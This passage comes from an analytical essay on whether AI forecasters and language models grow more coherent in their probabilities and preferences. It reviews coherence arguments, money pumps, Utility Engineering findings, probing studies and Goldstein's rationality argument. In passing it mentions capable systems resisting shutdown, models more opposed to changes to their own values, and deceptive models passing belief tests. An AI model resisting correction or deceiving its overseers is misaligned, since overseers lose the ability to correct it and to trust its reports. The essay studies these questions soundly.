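which is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 0.53 for 90%, and 1 for complete certainty. A score near 0 on everything reveals a model that always answers 50%. The overconfident 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, behaved more sensibly and was much more certain about real things than about invented ones. High scores don't mean that the answers are correct, however, so researchers still need some questions with known outcomes.

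Making the checks hard to predict also helps. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing them at random during training, or having an adversarial model write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. They expect that it would be hard for a model to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. That is plausible, but improving on one or two rules isn't enough, since ArbitrageForecaster did so without improving on other checks.

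Training on a consistency measure can also make it less useful as a test. Paleka and colleagues found correlations between consistency and accuracy in models that, as far as outsiders know, had not been trained to pass the consistency checks. If developers start rewarding consistency, those correlations could weaken or disappear. To find out whether this has happened, developers would need to keep some checks, and some questions with known outcomes, out of the training data.

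## What the trend says about convergence toward coherent agents

AI safety researchers took an interest in coherence long before anyone asked a language model about Taiwan. Many of them expected sufficiently capable AI systems to become expected utility maximisers, which are agents whose choices we can describe as maximising the probability-weighted value of outcomes. Stephen Omohundro published an early version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" is a well-known later one. It has three steps:

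1. An agent that we can't describe as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another one it could have chosen.
2. Training, competition or a system's attempts to improve itself will remove this behaviour from sufficiently capable systems.
3. Sufficiently capable systems will therefore act like expected utility maximisers.

People who make the argument often add that such systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down. If they are right, a fall in incoherence could be an early warning of this behavior.

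The usual illustration of the first step is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and pays a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and has paid three fees.

### Losses and preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to the first step. He checked the theorems that people cite for it and found that none of them proves it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about preferences between lotteries, or gambles with known probabilities. We can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

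- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

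Unlike this theorem, the Dutch book theorem is about losses, but it only constrains an agent's probabilities. An agent could have coherent probabilities and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. So even if the guaranteed betting profit against every model fell to zero, we wouldn't know whether the models' preferences were coherent. The complete class theorem connects avoiding bad strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

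Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so it isn't an expected utility maximiser.

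There is a money pump for this case too. An agent that has the egg and the dollar might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that gave up the egg and the dollar would refuse the egg alone.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can look ahead, this rule never makes it act against them. Suppose it turns down A to choose between B and C, and it likes B less than A. The rule then requires it to choose C. That would go against its preferences only if it liked C less than B. But then, by transitivity, it would also like C less than A, so it would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

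Some defenders of the argument reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result showing that agents must be consistent in a certain way to avoid a certain kind of loss, and the Dutch book theorem clearly qualifies. This use is reasonable, but it doesn't rescue the argument, which needs preferences to satisfy all four axioms. A reader commenting on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. He does show only that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid being exploited, not that capable AI systems will have such gaps. But that is enough to undermine the argument's first step, which claims that agents with gaps can't avoid exploitation.

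Thornley's rule may be hard for a language model to follow, because the agent must remember what it has turned down. A model that makes each choice in a new conversation has no such memory, so it could give up the egg and the dollar in one conversation and accept the egg alone in the next.

### From coherence to goals

Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" challenges the claim that expected utility maximisers will pursue goals. If an outcome can be a complete history of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a program that prints the letter A forever maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it always prints A and 0 to all others. Describing the program as an expected utility maximiser doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

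One reply is that this works only because the outcomes are so detailed. If outcomes are just amounts of money, a system that pays to make a series of trades that leaves it where it started isn't maximising any utility function that increases with money. Katja Grace's "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior" defends a weaker conclusion, that the disadvantages of incoherence push systems towards pursuing goals. This is more plausible than a proof that every capable system will become coherent, but it leaves open how strong the push is and what other forces oppose it.

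Coherent probabilities are even weaker evidence of goals. A printed table of weather forecasts can be perfectly coherent without having any goals, and a language model could likewise give coherent forecasts without pursuing any outcome. If an agent does have goals, coherence doesn't determine what they are. Andrews points out that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

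### Testing preferences

Economists test whether people's preferences are consistent by giving them budgets to spend at different prices. Suppose someone has $12. When apples cost $1 and bananas $2, they buy 2 apples and 5 bananas. When apples cost $2 and bananas $1, they buy 5 apples and 2 bananas. Each time, they could have bought the other basket for $9 and had $3 left over, so no utility function that values more of both fruits fits their choices.

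The Critical Cost Efficiency Index measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which the contradiction disappears, when we use the reduced budgets to judge what else the person could have afforded. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75, and a consistent shopper scores 1. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in each of four areas, better than people in similar experiments. But these tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

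Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in language models, although models that used more reasoning tokens did substantially better.

#### Preferences between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly showed each model two of these and told it to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

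They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these probabilities. In their model, the utility of outcome *x* varies from one choice to the next around an average μₓ, with variance σₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

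More capable models fitted this description better. Their choices were more decisive, and a utility function predicted them more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers to three comparisons are cycles.

The researchers also tested whether the utility a model assigns to a gamble equals the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when comparing "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with victories by particular candidates.

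These results are good evidence that larger models' stated preferences are more transitive, but weaker evidence about whether they are more complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. To tell gaps from indifference, they would have to improve one option slightly and check whether the model then reliably chose it, as Thornley does with the dollar.

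Asking in both orders can also hide exploitable behaviour. If a model always chooses the first option, combining the two orders gives each outcome a 50% chance, which looks like indifference. But someone who controlled the order could get the model to swap back and forth indefinitely, charging a fee each time if the model overlooked small costs. Cycles are also less likely when outcomes differ greatly in value, so a varied list may make preferences look more orderly than a list of outcomes with similar values would.

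In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly conclude that current methods of surveying a model's cultural values have significant limitations. They tested whether the results depend on the survey's design, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. Answers can fit a utility function well under one format and still change when the format does. So the fit that Mazeika and colleagues found doesn't show by itself that a model will act on the same values in other situations.

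#### Do the preferences guide choices?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities also predicted less restricted choices. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a Boston museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore have some predictive power beyond the original format, but the situations were imaginary, and the models often named something else.

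One result suggests that models do not become coherent in every respect. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later. As models became more capable, their answers fitted hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows.

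This pattern can make an agent exploitable. Suppose an agent values a payment due in *n* months by dividing it by 1 + 0.1*n*. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which it values at $923. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at $455 and $480, so it prefers the $1,200. It would pay a small fee now to switch from the $1,000 to the $1,200, and another a year later to switch back. The experiment didn't test for such reversals directly, because one of the options was always available immediately.

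The findings on power and value changes are mixed. More capable models assigned lower utility to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, while their moderate preference for non-coercive power didn't change with capability. They were also more opposed to future changes to their own values, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't mean the models actively resist them. The lower utility assigned to coercive power suggests that preferences can become more coherent without becoming more power-seeking.

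### Do stated probabilities guide decisions?

An expected utility maximiser needs beliefs and preferences that work together, but a model could give coherent probabilities when asked for forecasts and ignore them when making decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests for this in four medical tasks covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The researchers asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

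The first test checks whether the decision contains information that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If heart disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model must have used evidence that its 30% didn't reflect. A decision-maker who really believed the 30% would have had no such evidence. This holds whatever the decision-maker's utility function is, and even if their choices are partly random.

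All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To see how much information was missing from the stated probability, the researchers predicted the patients' true conditions from that probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% interval |
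|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

For the stronger models, the stated probabilities seem to contain most of the information behind the decisions. The second test was whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. But passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it states, because a model skilled enough at deception could pass them too.

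The researchers also used the law of iterated expectation to check whether the models' probabilities agreed with each other. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical baseline, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Agreement among a model's probabilities is therefore separate from agreement between its probabilities and its decisions, and progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other.

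### Probabilities inside the model

A model might also have more coherent beliefs than its answers suggest. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model's answers would be right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the model's stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. For two general-purpose GLM models, probes reduced the gap from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

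For the forecasting model, the probe was no better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. It mainly corrected the model's overconfidence. The probe was also trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, so some of its calibration may come from those outcomes rather than from a belief the model already held.

The written reasoning often did not explain the forecasts. The researchers removed news articles from the prompt one at a time, and in 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of them, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

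They also made a larger forecasting model, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning. On the main test set, it gave its usual answer 67% of the time, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. If a forecast is mostly settled before reasoning starts, it makes sense that longer reasoning does little to make it consistent with forecasts in other conversations.

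Sarfati and colleagues found that a model's internal activity contains useful information that its answers distort. They didn't ask about linked events, so their results don't show whether the internal estimates are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability.

### Exploitable by whom?

The second step of the argument is that exploitable behaviour will disappear. But a system can be incoherent without anyone being able to profit from it. The average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was about 0.2% of the amount staked. If trading cost 1% of the stake, a bettor who always traded would lose about 0.8% on average, though one who traded only on the few stock-days when the guaranteed profit exceeded 1% would still make money. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the average profit was almost 20%, so a bettor who always traded would still make almost 19% after the same cost.

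The bettor also has to find the contradictions, which is computationally intractable in general for a large set of linked events. The model loses no money on a contradiction that nobody can find. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) used a similar idea in a standard for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical statements. As Andrews describes it, no computable trading strategy should be able to earn unlimited profits against the reasoner. The reasoner can still make mistakes, as long as no such strategy can exploit them without limit.

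A capable system therefore has reason to remove contradictions that harm it enough to justify the effort of fixing them. These are likely to be large, easy to find, or between probabilities that it uses in related decisions. It has little reason to check every combination of distant events.

Hardly anyone bets against today's chatbots, so the pressure on them to be coherent comes mainly from training for useful and accurate answers. Training for accuracy gives little incentive to remove small contradictions, because the improvement in the Brier score depends on the square of the correction. Better models should therefore lose their large contradictions first and keep many small ones. The results so far fit this only loosely. Recent models rarely make conjunction errors, but the probabilities a GPT-5.1 system gave for opposites still missed the correct total of 100% by about 22 percentage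 points.

### Which agent has to be coherent?

The argument also assumes that we know which system is the agent. If two people disagree about the chance of rain, a bookmaker can bet with both and make a sure profit from the pair. Neither is irrational, and one may win money. The disagreement is a problem for both only if they share their finances.

The same is true of two conversations with one model. Gemini's forecasts for Taiwan implied a 35% chance of a blockade in one conversation and 12% in the other. If two unconnected users asked the questions, they would share no loss. But suppose one company uses the model both to buy and to sell insurance. The model pays $30 in the first conversation for cover that pays out $100 if there is a blockade, then sells the same cover for $15 in the second. The company loses $15 whether or not there is a blockade, even if nobody deliberately exploits the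 inconsistency.

In this case, the company has an incentive to make the whole system coherent, but it doesn't have to change the model. It could store the model's forecasts in a shared database, ask related questions together, or have ordinary software check the prices. The system might then become hard to exploit even if the model still contradicted itself between conversations. We could learn little about such a system from trends in the model's coherence.

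Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found a model's budget choices to be much less consistent when prompts gave it specialised roles, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. Preferences, like probabilities, are therefore best compared within a single role.

### Can a language model ever be ideally rational?

Goldstein (2024), in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the way language models produce text prevents them from ever being fully coherent. A model chooses an answer by how likely it is as a continuation of the prompt, but an agent should choose the action with the highest expected value. Goldstein argues that these are different calculations and that a system built for the first can't reliably do the second.

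In his main example, A and B can't both happen, and the model is unsure which of three sets of probabilities is right. Each set is coherent, so the probability of "A or B" is always the sum of the probabilities of A and B.

| Set of probabilities | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
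| Likeliest answer | – | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | – | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A model that always gives the most likely answer puts A at 30% and B at 40%, because the first set has the largest weight. But it puts "A or B" at 30%, because the second and third sets both give that figure and together outweigh the first. If each bet pays $100, betting at these probabilities means buying a bet on A for $30, buying one on B for $40 and selling one on "A or B" for $30. Together, these bets lose $40 whatever happens.

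Preferences can become inconsistent in the same way. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. It then has a 60% chance each of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it always gives the most likely answer, its preferences form a cycle.

The argument assumes that the probabilities of different answers reflect a coherent view of the events, and that the model remains uncertain about which number to give. Goldstein states both assumptions and argues that training to predict text favours them, because people's statements about probability vary and an accurate predictor has to reflect that variation.

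Real models often break the second assumption. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number on all five runs for 95% of the questions about share returns. Developers train chatbots to do much more than predict text, and they can reward a forecaster for the accuracy of its stated probabilities. The output stage doesn't prevent a model from first working out the weighted averages in the table and then giving the coherent answers of 21%, 25% and 46% with near certainty. A model that reasons before answering can even write out the calculation, as Gemma 4 did when it applied Bayes' rule exactly to the invented proteins.

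The first assumption also fits poorly with the evidence. If a model's answers varied around a coherent view, averaging many answers to each question would give the weighted averages and remove the incoherence. But pooling ten runs of the GPT-5.1 system removed less than half of the squared error. Much of that system's incoherence therefore seems to come from a different source than the one Goldstein describes.

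His argument works better as an explanation of how a model can become incoherent than as a proof that every model must be. The "never" in the title is too strong. Even a model that always fell slightly short of ideal rationality could be too coherent for anyone to exploit profitably.

Goldstein also argues that this incoherence counts against language models having beliefs and desires. *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024) makes a related argument, that thinkers are rational by nature and ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. Both arguments need a standard of rationality that people can meet. Perfect coherence can't be that standard, since most of Tversky and Kahneman's students got the Linda problem wrong and still had beliefs. Goldstein accepts this, but replies that people's mistakes are departures from a tendency to act on their beliefs and desires, whereas a language model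 just follows its word probabilities. But those probabilities come from calculations inside the model, and describing the last step doesn't rule out beliefs or goals in the earlier ones.

Goldstein sees a possible safety benefit, because people might be able to drain a rogue AI's resources with a money pump. He acknowledges that a model can avoid this within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier choices, so he suggests that shorter conversations might be safer. But an AI system that checked a record of its past trades before each new one would have much the same protection, however short its conversations were.
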